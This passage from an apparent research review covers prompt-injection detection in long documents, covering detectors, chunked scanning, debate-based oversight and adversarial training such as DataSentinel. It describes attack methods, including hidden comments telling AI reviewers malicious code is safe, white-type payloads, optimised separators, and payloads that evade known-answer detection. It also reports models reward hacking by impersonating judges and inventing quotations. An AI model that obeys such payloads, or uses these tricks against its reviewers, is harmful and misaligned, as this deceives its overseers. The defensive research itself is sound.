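It is also uncertain how well the search works on long documents. Jia and colleagues break down the running time for two text lengths, 76 and 356 words, which took about 10 and 22 seconds. *RedVisor* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, objects to the amount of computation such repeated scanning requires. I also worry about accuracy, because the group search needs a detector that works on long text. On a 300-page document, its first query would cover about 150 pages, and if the detector missed the payload there, the search would continue in the wrong half.

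### Prompting a general model to find and remove payloads

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompts an off-the-shelf language model, without further training, to say whether a text contains an injection and, if so, to copy it out. The copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, so a program searches for the same words in the same order, allows any characters between them, and deletes the match. If a finder quotes from memory, the program that scores it needs similar tolerance, or it will reject correct spans over a missing comma.

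On AgentDojo, PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 missed 0.13 per cent of contaminated texts and flagged 0.56 per cent of clean ones, and attack success fell from 54.53 per cent to zero. With the older GPT-3.5, it missed 15.74 per cent and flagged 11.24 per cent. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, flagged 62.57 per cent of clean texts when it answered directly and missed 75.71 per cent of contaminated ones when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors either way. A designer who uses a small model to save money may therefore find that training cannot easily bring its error rate below a certain level.

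Shi and colleagues also tested agents protected by PromptArmor against AgentVigil, a program that refines attacks by trial and error, and only 0.34 per cent of attacks succeeded. But they do not report how closely the deleted text matched the payload, so a deletion would count as a success even if it removed just enough of a payload to disable it, or removed legitimate text as well.

Work from 2026 relies more on context. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) looks for sentences that are incompatible with the user's instruction, then extends the search to neighbouring sentences to remove the whole passage. *DriftNet* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.979, but the spans it marks are steps in a record of an AI agent's actions rather than words in a document.

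*WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first picks out the parts of a web page that could carry an attack, such as pop-ups, forms and comments. A second model then checks each part against the rest of the page. The average overlap was 0.987, compared with 0.173 for PromptLocate. The comparison puts PromptLocate at a disadvantage because several of the attacks contain no explicit instruction and any mark on a clean page scores zero. Also, unlike sentences in a contract, comments and forms on a web page have code marking where they begin and end, and the overlap counts those ready-made parts.

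Both halves of the method matter. The full WebSentinel system missed 1.2 per cent of one class of attack, but it missed 62.3 per cent without the first step. When the second model saw each part without the surrounding page, it missed 49.7 per cent.

### What length does

A payload of fixed size makes up a smaller share of a longer document, and defences built for short texts may miss it. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on papers, résumés, code reviews and emails of up to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Attacks on MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore injections, had success rates near zero on earlier benchmarks, but one simple attack succeeded every time on the synthetic papers in *LongPIBench*.

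That comparison changes the task along with the length. *MINE* (2026) has a cleaner test set, which pairs 694 short passages with expanded versions averaging 4,032 words. The surrounding text also matters. *Confidently Wrong* placed one instruction in 600 characters of either coherent text or neutral padding, and the detector ProtectAI-v2 scored it 0.007 in the coherent text and 0.600 in the padding. A finder trained on payloads in padding would therefore be poorly prepared for real documents.

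Cloudflare's *Threat report* (April 2026) covers much larger files, though they contain code rather than prose. The company took 100 scripts from its platform that it had confirmed were malicious or abusive and added comments telling AI reviewers the code was safe. Seven unnamed models judged the scripts in 18,400 calls. Cloudflare counted a detection when a model called the script malicious, whether or not it found the comments.

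On average, the models detected 67.3 per cent of the unaltered scripts. Detection fell to 53.3 per cent when the comments made up less than 1 per cent of a file, and rose to about 98 per cent when they made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare's explanation is that a few comments influence a model's verdict, while a large number makes it more likely to flag the file. The results by file size suggest another explanation.

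| File size | Scripts | Detected with no comments | With 1 comment | With 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Twenty comments make up a much smaller share of a 3 MB file than of a small one, so the group of files with under 1 per cent comments probably contains most of the huge scripts, which the models usually missed anyway. Within each size group, the comments changed detection by only a few points.

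The fall to between 12 and 18 per cent for files over 3 MB also has two possible causes. No model could take in more than 2.8 MB, so every model received a shortened version of these files, and the malicious part may have been cut. Cloudflare says that models also missed malicious code that was in the text they received, but the table doesn't separate the two causes. All 100 scripts were malicious, so the study gives no false-alarm rate.

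### Reading in chunks

Many detectors can't process a long document all at once. Of the 14 that *Passing the Test You Trained On* examines, ten read at most 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words, at a time. Some of these drop the rest, so they would miss a payload on page 140 however good they are at detection.

Detectors usually handle a long document by cutting it into chunks, scoring each one and flagging the document if any score exceeds a threshold. The more chunks there are, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean chunks, and the errors are independent, it will flag a clean document of 100 chunks with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. To keep that probability at 1 per cent, it would have to wrongly flag only about one clean chunk in 10,000.

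Heimann and colleagues saw the effect in 1,193 real contracts. Before anyone had added a payload, two of the 11 guards flagged over 90 per cent of the contracts in each of two collections. Another flagged none of these clean contracts, but it barely distinguished attacked contracts from clean ones.

Adjusting the threshold to the document's length may help. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) slides a short window along each email and keeps the highest score. At 2,000 words, attacked texts still nearly always scored higher than clean ones, but the detector flagged every clean text at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The best threshold that caught every payload still flagged 29.6 per cent of clean texts.

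Splitting a document into chunks doesn't remove the problem of context, either. ProtectAI v1 recognised three of four bluntly worded payloads when Heimann and colleagues presented them alone. It flagged only 2 per cent of the contracts that contained those three, even though it read at most 512 tokens at a time.

A window boundary can also cut a payload in two. Overlapping windows help with short payloads. If each window holds 1,024 tokens and a new one starts every 768, any payload of up to 256 tokens appears whole in at least one window. Overlap doesn't help when an attacker splits a payload into pieces and places them far apart.

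Jia and colleagues tested a payload split over three consecutive product reviews, placed among seven honest ones. When their retrained detector read each review separately, it missed 32 per cent of the contaminated reviews and wrongly flagged 44 per cent of the honest ones. With the group search, those rates fell to 2 and 1 per cent. Reading more text together makes split payloads easier to find, but it also surrounds each piece with more honest text, so the approach may not scale from ten reviews to several hundred pages.

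A second pass can filter out false alarms. Heimann and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 screen every contract and sent only the ones it flagged to the stronger Opus 4.8. Together they caught 90 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms on clean contracts, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus throughout. Opus also cleared harmless instructions to AI systems, which Haiku had flagged 80 per cent of the time.

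A finder's second pass covers only the passages flagged in the first, so the first pass should flag a passage when in doubt. The finder might collect weakly suspicious passages from every chunk and then read them together, which would give it some chance of connecting pieces of a payload from distant pages.

### When the finder obeys the payload

A finder built on a language model has to read the payload, and may follow it. In PromptArmor's tests, attacks succeeded about 55 per cent of the time against an unprotected agent running on GPT-4.1, but the same model missed very few of them when its task was to look for injections. This is only partly reassuring, because most of those payloads were written for agents carrying out tasks, not for reviewers.

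Cloudflare's comments did address reviewers, and their effect varied by model. Twenty comments lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90 to 67 per cent and raised another's from 65 to 75 per cent, while one flagship model stayed at 67 per cent. With 1,000 comments, two flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict. An attacker can therefore get past a reviewer by preventing a verdict, if the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as a pass. When a report is malformed, the software should send the document to a person, and training should count the report as a miss.

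Cloudflare recommends deleting comments from code before a model reads it, which works because the program runs the same without them. The same defense doesn't suit a contract, where any sentence may affect the meaning. The training game gives the finder some practice at resisting payloads, since the inserter can win by persuading it not to report one. Limiting the finder's output to a verdict, a quotation and a short explanation would also restrict what a successful payload could make it do.

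### The extracted text and the visible page

The finder usually receives text that software has extracted from a file, while the judge may look at the page itself. Wang and colleagues' results on web pages show how much each method can miss. When GPT-4o read the page text with PromptArmor's prompt, it missed 65.3 per cent of pop-up attacks but only 1.8 per cent of attacks that add or duplicate form fields. When it was given screenshots and a different prompt, it missed 24.5 per cent of the pop-ups and 84.7 per cent of the form attacks, which barely change the page's appearance. Flagging a page when either method detects an attack would catch more of both types, but it would also include the false alarms from both methods.

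Before the finder starts, a program can make the comparison Lin proposed, which exposes white type and doctored fonts. The program extracts the document's text, turns each page into an image, reads the image with character-recognition software and compares the two versions. Words that only the character-recognition software finds may be inside a picture, where a text-based reviewer would never see them.

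A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because character recognition makes mistakes and files can legitimately contain image descriptions for blind readers. The finder should treat mismatches as a short list of passages to examine before it searches the rest of the document.

When the finder reports a hidden passage, it should give the passage's position and show the extracted text beside an image of that part of the page. Otherwise, a judge who checks the page for a quotation in white type will see a blank margin and may conclude that the finder invented it.

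## How the finder's report reaches the judge

After finding a suspicious passage, the finder must convince a judge who hasn't read the document. It can submit a one-sided report that quotes the passage and explains what the passage would make an AI system do. Alternatively, it can debate an opponent who argues that the document is clean. The evidence on whether an opponent helps comes from questions about short stories, science, mathematics and code, so it applies to hidden instructions only by analogy.

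### A debate about one passage

A debate about a payload, adapted from published protocols, could run as follows.

1. The finder reads the whole document, quotes one passage with its position, and argues briefly that the passage is an instruction to an AI system that the user would not want followed.
2. A program searches the document for the quotation and either marks it as verified or deletes it.
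3. The opponent, which has also read the document, replies. It may quote other passages, such as a heading which shows that the sentence belongs to a form for human applicants, and the program checks those too.
4. The judge reads this exchange, but not the document, and upholds or rejects the accusation.

The opponent cannot prove that every page is clean by quoting from the document, so it has to contest the passage the finder chose. This keeps the dispute small enough for the judge to follow.

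The program confirms only that the quoted words occur in the document. If a payload reads like an ordinary note on house style, the judge may see nothing wrong with it, and the opponent can truthfully say that such notes are common. The finder then needs other evidence, such as summaries a test reader writes with and without the passage. The judge may also believe a false accusation if the finder quotes a real sentence from a manual out of context and describes a sinister purpose, though a capable opponent can supply the context. During training, the inserter could play the opponent on documents it has altered, but clean documents need an equally good opponent, or false accusations will go unanswered.

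If the finder misses the payload, there is no debate and the document passes.

### Judges who cannot read the source

The closest experiments use QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters can read the story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports this experiment with 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and judges were right in 74 per cent of 96 sessions. The debates were also shorter and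 revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average.

A finder that reports without an opponent is in the position of a consultant, who argues for one answer to a judge with nobody arguing against it. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. But an opponent has to be good to help. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78 per cent of the time in debates and 80 per cent in consultancies, which is not a significant difference.

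Michael and colleagues also examined the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. In 46 per cent of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, and in 38 per cent the judge had overlooked a clear argument. A quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

Language models can replace the human judges, with more modest results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested four judge models on nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater. In the three tasks based on an article that the judge could not see, a tool checked the debaters' quotations. Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy. It also beat letting the judge guess without the article, except for the weakest judge, Gemma7B. But every judge did better still when it read the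 article. Debate therefore makes sense only when the judge lacks the time or capacity to read the document itself.

In one version of the same experiments, the expert chose its own side, as a finder does when it decides whether to accuse. Without an opponent, the expert was about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent, judges were much better at noticing wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting correct ones. On the article tasks the expert chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, so the opponent lowered overall accuracy. How much an opponent helps therefore depends on how often the finder is wrong.

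Neither of these studies trained its debaters to win. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using Llama3-8B, a small open model, again on QuALITY. The model debated a copy of itself and produced two alternative speeches at each turn. A judge model gave its confidence in each side at the end of the debate, and training favoured speeches that led to higher confidence. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on human verdicts.

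Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 new questions, although they were rewarded only for winning, not for being correct. Training a consultant to persuade the judge did not produce this improvement. The trained debater also quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than before, while the trained consultant quoted fewer. This is encouraging for a finder, whose main task is to quote the right passage.

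The opponent's replies seem to have contributed little. Judges were right 77 per cent of the time in debates and 68 per cent with a lone consultant. When they read a case for each answer, written by consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, they were right 75 per cent of the time. Single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, worked as well as two-turn debates. Seeing the evidence for both answers helped the judge most. In a clean document, the opponent has no comparable evidence to quote, so replies may matter more for payloads than they did for stories.

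### What later work on debate adds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped the judge with only some pairs of models. The judge could see the whole of each code or logic problem and a proposed answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with that answer. Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

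In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objection without checking it. A single critique gave most of the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues sensibly suggest measuring, before deployment, whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims. A finder that has read the document will usually know better than the judge where to look, but it may be no better at deciding whether a quoted sentence is an attack.

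In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train larger models with a weaker, fixed judge. One role solved mathematics problems and the other criticised the solutions. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy fell after an early peak of 72.6 per cent. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent.

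The critic developed problems that could also arise when training a finder. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was swayed by length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because objecting earned it more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning short, the critic routinely made up quotations, and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply in an extra turn made this weakened judge more reliable.

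*Research update* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which the critic also learned to exploit the judge, but the solver's accuracy still rose.

A program that checks quotations would remove made-up ones, but a finder could still make false accusations about real sentences. This is another reason to score accusations against the program's record, as in the rules described earlier, rather than by the judge's ruling.

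An additional experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues supports that choice. They froze the solver and trained the critic using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy, or that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely. A finder could therefore first learn from the record to locate payloads, and then learn to explain them.

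Human judges may benefit more from debate than AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started, by design, with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while hearing from one expert left it roughly unchanged. In a version with several judges, weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

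Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These debates had no source document to quote from, which may have made them harder to judge than a dispute over one passage. Even so, human judges' accuracy of 57.6 per cent is too low to justify seriously penalising a document's author based on a debate alone.

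### Critics trained on planted bugs

CriticGPT, the OpenAI model trained on bugs planted by contractors, is the closest precedent for a finder trained on planted payloads. McAleese and colleagues compared it with contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors preferred the models' critiques of code with planted bugs to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time. For code with naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63 per cent of the time.

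Some of the skill carried over to natural bugs. CriticGPT found more of them, and made fewer spurious claims, than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. But its advantage over the full ChatGPT was smaller on natural bugs than on planted ones, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Similarly, if the inserter seldom hides payloads in tables or footnotes, the finder may learn that reporting payloads there isn't rewarded.

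The natural bugs in this comparison were also fairly easy, because a person had already spotted each one. On a harder task, contractors had to choose between a working and a faulty solution to a competition problem, and the critics did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critics could not find the bugs, and a report helps the judge only if the finder has located the problem.

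Critics caught the planted bug about 54 per cent of the time even in the tenth of cases where the largest tampering classifier was most confidently wrong. A low suspicion score for a whole document is therefore a poor reason not to search it for a passage containing hidden instructions.

CriticGPT reported invented or trivial problems much less often than ChatGPT but much more often than human reviewers. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft and deleted the comments they disagreed with were about as thorough as the model alone and reported fewer invented problems. A judge who reviews the finder's accusations has a similar role, although the contractors could read all of the code.

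*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a critic's skill adds, using ten programming questions and up to 20 attempts at each solution. Selecting the attempts the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting better critiques as well brought only small gains that were not statistically significant. A test with ten questions could easily have missed a real improvement, but the results give some reason to think that adding a critic helps more than improving one.

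### Why most accusations can be wrong

Even a good finder can produce mostly false alarms if payloads are rare. Suppose a finder with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate screens 1,000 documents, 20 of which contain a payload. It will correctly report 18 of those 20, but it will also report 49 of the 980 clean documents. Only 18 of its 67 reports, or about 27 per cent, will be right.

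A finder trained on documents of which half are contaminated would meet very different odds.

| Per 1,000 documents | 2% contaminated | 50% contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated documents | 20 | 500 |
| Correct reports | 18 | 450 |
| Clean documents | 980 | 500 |
| False reports | 49 | 25 |
| Share of reports that are right | 27% | 95% |

The finder's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both columns. But during training, about 95 per cent of its accusations are right, and it learns to be that confident in them. If it reports the same confidence in ordinary use, it will badly mislead the judge.

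The correction uses odds, which are the probability that a passage is a payload divided by the probability that it isn't. If payloads and clean documents look the same in training as in use, and only their proportions differ, then

odds in use = odds in training × (share contaminated in use ÷ share clean in use)

when half the training documents were contaminated. With 2 per cent contaminated, the multiplier is 0.02/0.98, or 1/49. A passage that the finder rates at 95 per cent has training odds of 19 to 1. Its odds in use are 19/49, which is a probability of about 28 per cent.

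The threshold for accusing shifts in the same way. With the false-accusation penalty of 3 used earlier, the finder should accuse only above a probability of 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1. In the ordinary collection, that requires training odds of 147 to 1, or about 99.3 per cent confidence on the training scale.

It still makes sense to train on a set in which half the documents are contaminated, because a finder trained with a payload in only one document out of 50 would get little practice. The designer can correct the probabilities afterwards or finish training on a more realistic mixture. Both approaches require an estimate of how common payloads are, which will vary between collections. In a collection where only 0.2 per cent of the documents are contaminated, the same finder's reports are right about 3.5 per cent of the time.

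The problem also occurred in practice with CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues ran on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a flaw, contractors agreed 24 per cent of the time that the flaw substantially lowered the answer's rating, so most of its reports concerned minor flaws or none. The reports were still useful, because only 6 per cent of supposedly flawless answers received a similarly poor rating when a second contractor rated them without a critique.

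The judge can filter the finder's reports. If it upholds 95 per cent of the correct accusations in the first example and rejects 80 per cent of the false ones, about 17 correct and 10 false accusations remain, so 64 per cent of those it upholds are correct. The judge examines 67 passages instead of reading 1,000 documents, but the two payloads that the finder missed never reach it.

The judge can be miscalibrated too. Arnesen and colleagues wanted a judge that started from even odds, because each side was right half the time in their experiments. Such a judge would uphold too many accusations in an ordinary collection. The report should therefore include the approximate share of the finder's past accusations in that collection that proved correct. If that share is 27 per cent, an opponent is also likely to be worth using, unlike in the experiments where the expert was right 88 per cent of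 the time.

### When the quotation reaches an AI judge

When the finder quotes a payload accurately, the quotation becomes part of an AI judge's input, and the judge may obey it, whereas a person could read it without being tempted to. The payloads that Lin found in preprints were addressed to AI reviewers, and an AI judge is a kind of reviewer. Such a payload could still succeed after the finder had found it, by getting the judge to reject the accusation.

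In the mathematics experiments without a critic, the solver began to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic, such as a statement that the judge was convinced. Nobody had instructed it to do this, but 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such remarks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that these tricks were associated with high rewards for wrong answers. An inserter whose reward depended on the judge's ruling might likewise learn to write payloads aimed at the judge.

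The report's format can reduce the risk. The options below follow from how injection works, and the comparison between them is based on reasoning, not experiments.

| What the AI judge reads | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The exact quotation, labelled as untrusted text | The judge can assess the wording | The judge may still obey it |
| The position and a description in the finder's words | The judge doesn't see the payload's wording | The judge has to trust the description, and the finder may copy the payload into it |
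| Fixed fields, such as whom the passage addresses and what it asks for, filled in from a list | There is no room for free text | Unusual payloads may not fit the list |
| A test reader's output with and without the passage | The judge sees the effect directly | It needs extra runs, and the output may repeat the payload |

Fixed fields seem the safest starting point. The finder submits the exact span to the program, which checks that the words occur at the stated position but does not pass them to the judge. A test reader's output can support the claim about the passage's effect. In the contract example, the judge would learn that the test reader's summary leaves out the penalty clause unless the passage is removed. The program could reduce the test reader's output to a yes or no for each important clause, so that no text written under the payload's influence reaches the judge.

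The disadvantage of giving the judge only fixed fields is that it can't assess the wording for itself. A finder that misdescribed an innocent sentence would be harder to catch, and the opponent would have to contest the description using fixed fields of its own. One AI judge could instead read the exact quotation while a second reads only the fields. If they disagree, a person should read the passage, since the hidden instruction may have influenced the first judge or the finder may have misled the second.

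Neither judge needs access to email, files or other tools. If each can only uphold or reject an accusation, a payload that takes control of one can do no more than change its verdict.

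## Detectors and verifiers trained against an opponent that adapts

Several published systems train a detector or verifier against an opponent that adapts, as the training game would, but none has to mark a passage in a long document. Their test results are more informative when someone uninvolved in the training wrote the attacks.

*RADAR* (2023) was an early example, for detecting machine-written text. Hu, Chen and Ho trained a paraphraser to reword a language model's output so that a detector would take it for human writing, while training the detector on the reworded text. They also tested the detector on paraphrases by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which wasn't used in the training. This attacker was independent but not adaptive, because nothing rewarded it for getting past the detector. Researchers have since applied the same kind of adversarial training to prompt injection.

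### A secret key and a deliberately gullible model

DataSentinel, the detector that PromptLocate builds on, uses known-answer detection. A program prompts the detecting model to repeat a secret key, which is a random string, and to ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the model's output, the program flags the text. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) traces the technique to a 2022 social media post by Yohei Nakajima.

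*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found known-answer detection the most effective of the detection methods it compared, but it still missed many payloads. In this method, a model is told to repeat a key, and a payload goes undetected if the model still repeats it. In tests by Liu, Jia and colleagues, the method used with an ordinary model flagged up to 10 per cent of clean texts, depending on the task, and missed up to 21 per cent of the payloads from one optimised attack.

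An ordinary model resists payloads too well to be a reliable detector. Liu, Jia and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the detecting model to be more susceptible to injection, so that almost any instruction in the text would make it fail to output the key. This susceptibility is safe in itself because the program only checks the model's output for the key and doesn't act on anything else in it. A separate model, the target system, does the user's work.

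### The minimax objective

The training is a minimax problem: the attacker looks for the text that does the detector the most damage, and the detector changes to make that worst case as mild as possible. Both sides' scores use a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to some desired output. A low loss means the model is likely to produce that output. Two losses matter:

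- K(x) is the detector's loss on the secret key when it reads text x. It is low when the detector is likely to repeat the key and pass the text as clean.
- T(x) is the target system's loss on the output the attacker wants. It is low when the payload works.

The attacker chooses a contaminated text to make −K − αT as large as possible, so it wants both losses to be low. The detector's training then solves

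minimise over detectors: average of [max over contaminated texts of (−K − αT)] + β × average K on clean texts.

Suppose α is 1, the detector gives the key a probability of 0.9, and the target system gives the attacker's output a probability of 0.5. The attacker's score is −0.11 − 0.69 = −0.80. If training lowers the detector's probability for the key to 0.01, the attacker's score for the same payload falls to −4.61 − 0.69 = −5.30.

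The detector can't change T. Like the steering test in the rules for documents, T keeps the attacker from scoring well with harmless text. The last term discourages false alarms. Without it, the detector could score well by forgetting the key whatever it read. The constants α and β weight these two terms. Liu, Jia and colleagues set both to 1 and found that error rates stayed low over a broad range of values.

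### The alternating algorithm

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a language model, so the algorithm takes turns.

1. From a set of 500 summarisation tasks, the program draws one at random as the attacker's task and treats the others as users' tasks.
2. It freezes the detector and optimises a separator, a short string placed between the clean text and the attacker's instruction. It uses GCG, the method that produces unreadable strings, and looks for one separator that works for every combination of tasks.
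3. It freezes the separator and updates the detector for 500 steps on equal numbers of contaminated and clean texts.
4. It returns to the first step, for three rounds in all.

The whole procedure took about three hours on one graphics processor, and Liu, Jia and colleagues put the rental cost at 90 cents. The cost is low partly because the attacker changes only the separator, whereas an inserter chooses what to say and where to say it. By default, the attacker gets ten search steps per round, although the developers found consistently good results only above 100 when they compared settings.

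### DataSentinel's tests

Liu, Jia and colleagues used seven kinds of user task, such as spam detection and grammar correction. The attacker had nine possible tasks: the same seven, disabling the application, and stealing its instructions. Combining these tasks with nine existing attacks produced 35,700 contaminated texts. In experiments with six language models, the false-alarm rate stayed close to zero and the miss rate never exceeded 0.07.

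The nine attacks were independent of DataSentinel's training in one respect, since other people had developed most of them and their separators looked nothing like the one from training. But none was designed to evade DataSentinel, so Liu, Jia and colleagues added three adaptive attacks of their own, two written by hand and one optimised with GCG. DataSentinel missed none of the handwritten ones. The table gives its miss rates for the optimised attack, with those of two alternatives. The attacker's task was always sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is positive or negative.

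| User's task | Ordinary known-answer detection | Fine-tuned on a fixed attack | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentence detection | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Grammar correction | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Hate speech detection | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Logical inference | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Spam detection | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Summarisation | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

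The middle column is the best evidence here for training against an opponent that adapts. The detector in that column was also trained to be gullible, and for 3,000 steps compared with DataSentinel's 1,500, but it was trained on only one simple kind of attack. On the first six tasks, it missed between 16 and 43 per cent of the payloads, while DataSentinel missed at most 6 per cent.

GCG produced both the training attacks and these test attacks, so DataSentinel may have learned some patterns specific to GCG. The test attack had more freedom, though, because it could rewrite the entire text. Recognising GCG's patterns also can't explain the whole difference, because one of the handwritten attacks got past the detector with fixed training 98 per cent of the time on grammar correction, and DataSentinel caught it every time.

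The last row shows a weakness that Liu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge. If an application rates reviews as positive or negative, an attacker may be able to get the rating they want by adding carefully chosen fake review text, which contains no instruction for the detector to follow. A finder trained to look for instructions would probably miss such text too.

The DataSentinel paper also acknowledges that its detector can raise false alarms. Because the detector reacts to any instruction, it may flag one that the user included on purpose. The clean texts in the tests were mostly short items such as text messages and sentences from film reviews, so a low false-alarm rate on them is weak evidence that the rate would be low on manuals and application forms.

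Liu, Jia and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier, which answers "clean" or "contaminated", with and without the game. Averaged over the seven tasks, the game lowered its false-alarm rate from 0.72 to 0.53 and its miss rate on one optimised attack from 0.34 to 0.29. The classifier was still useless, while the same kind of game produced a nearly perfect known-answer detector. The classifier started from only 1,000 examples, so it might have done better with more. This comparison matters more for a finder than the more prominent ones do, because a finder also reports its verdict directly, so the success of DataSentinel's game may not carry over to it.

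### The criticism of known-answer detection

A few months later, an outside team defeated DataSentinel without any optimisation in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025). The attacker doesn't know the secret key, but the key and the payload are in the same prompt, so the model that reads the payload can also read the key. A missing key shows that the model was distracted, but the model can return the correct key and still follow the payload.

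They divide the detector's misses into two kinds. In the first, the detector ignores the payload and repeats the key, with probability ε₁. In the second, it obeys the payload, with probability ε₂, and produces the key anyway because the attacker planned for that. Against an attack of this class,

miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂.

Making the detector more likely to follow payloads lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂. A detector that followed every payload would have ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 1, and would miss every attack of this class. The tendency to follow payloads that made DataSentinel sensitive to ordinary attacks therefore also makes it easy to control.

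The experiments support this. Choudhary and colleagues used the detector that DataSentinel's developers had released. They could query it and knew the wording of the detection instruction, but they could not see the weights and did not know the key. DataSentinel detected between 1.3 and 12.7 per cent of the contaminated texts for six of the attacker's seven tasks. The full attack had to evade the detector and also control the target system. Its highest success rate was 88.8 per cent, for sentiment analysis on Claude 4 Sonnet.

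On the seventh task, summarisation, DataSentinel detected 53.5 per cent. It had been trained only on summarisation tasks. One would expect this result if some of its protection depended on the kind of task it was trained on, which is the main worry about a finder.

DataSentinel's developers had already tested attacks of this general class. Choudhary and colleagues describe their attack as structurally similar to the earlier handwritten ones, which DataSentinel had caught every time. The developers had tried only weak attacks of this class, so their perfect score did not show that a stronger one existed. A larger study later in 2025, covered in a later section, broke twelve defences with attacks designed against each of them, so DataSentinel's failure was not just bad luck.

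The criticism has limits. Choudhary and colleagues replaced the whole text with the attack, and did not test whether it works as well from the middle of a contract. The flaw is also specific to known-answer detection, in which the detector signals an attack by obeying it, and does not apply to adversarial training in general. A finder instead has to quote the payload to score.

DataSentinel's developers do not appear to have published a direct reply. PromptLocate, from an overlapping team, withstood attacks on its retrained version of the detector, but its developers again designed the attacks themselves. Choudhary and colleagues doubt that more training can solve the problem, because an attacker can express the same idea in a practically unlimited number of ways. Training would also have to teach the detector to obey payloads in general but disobey those that ask for the key.

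### AEGIS: evolving prompts instead of weights

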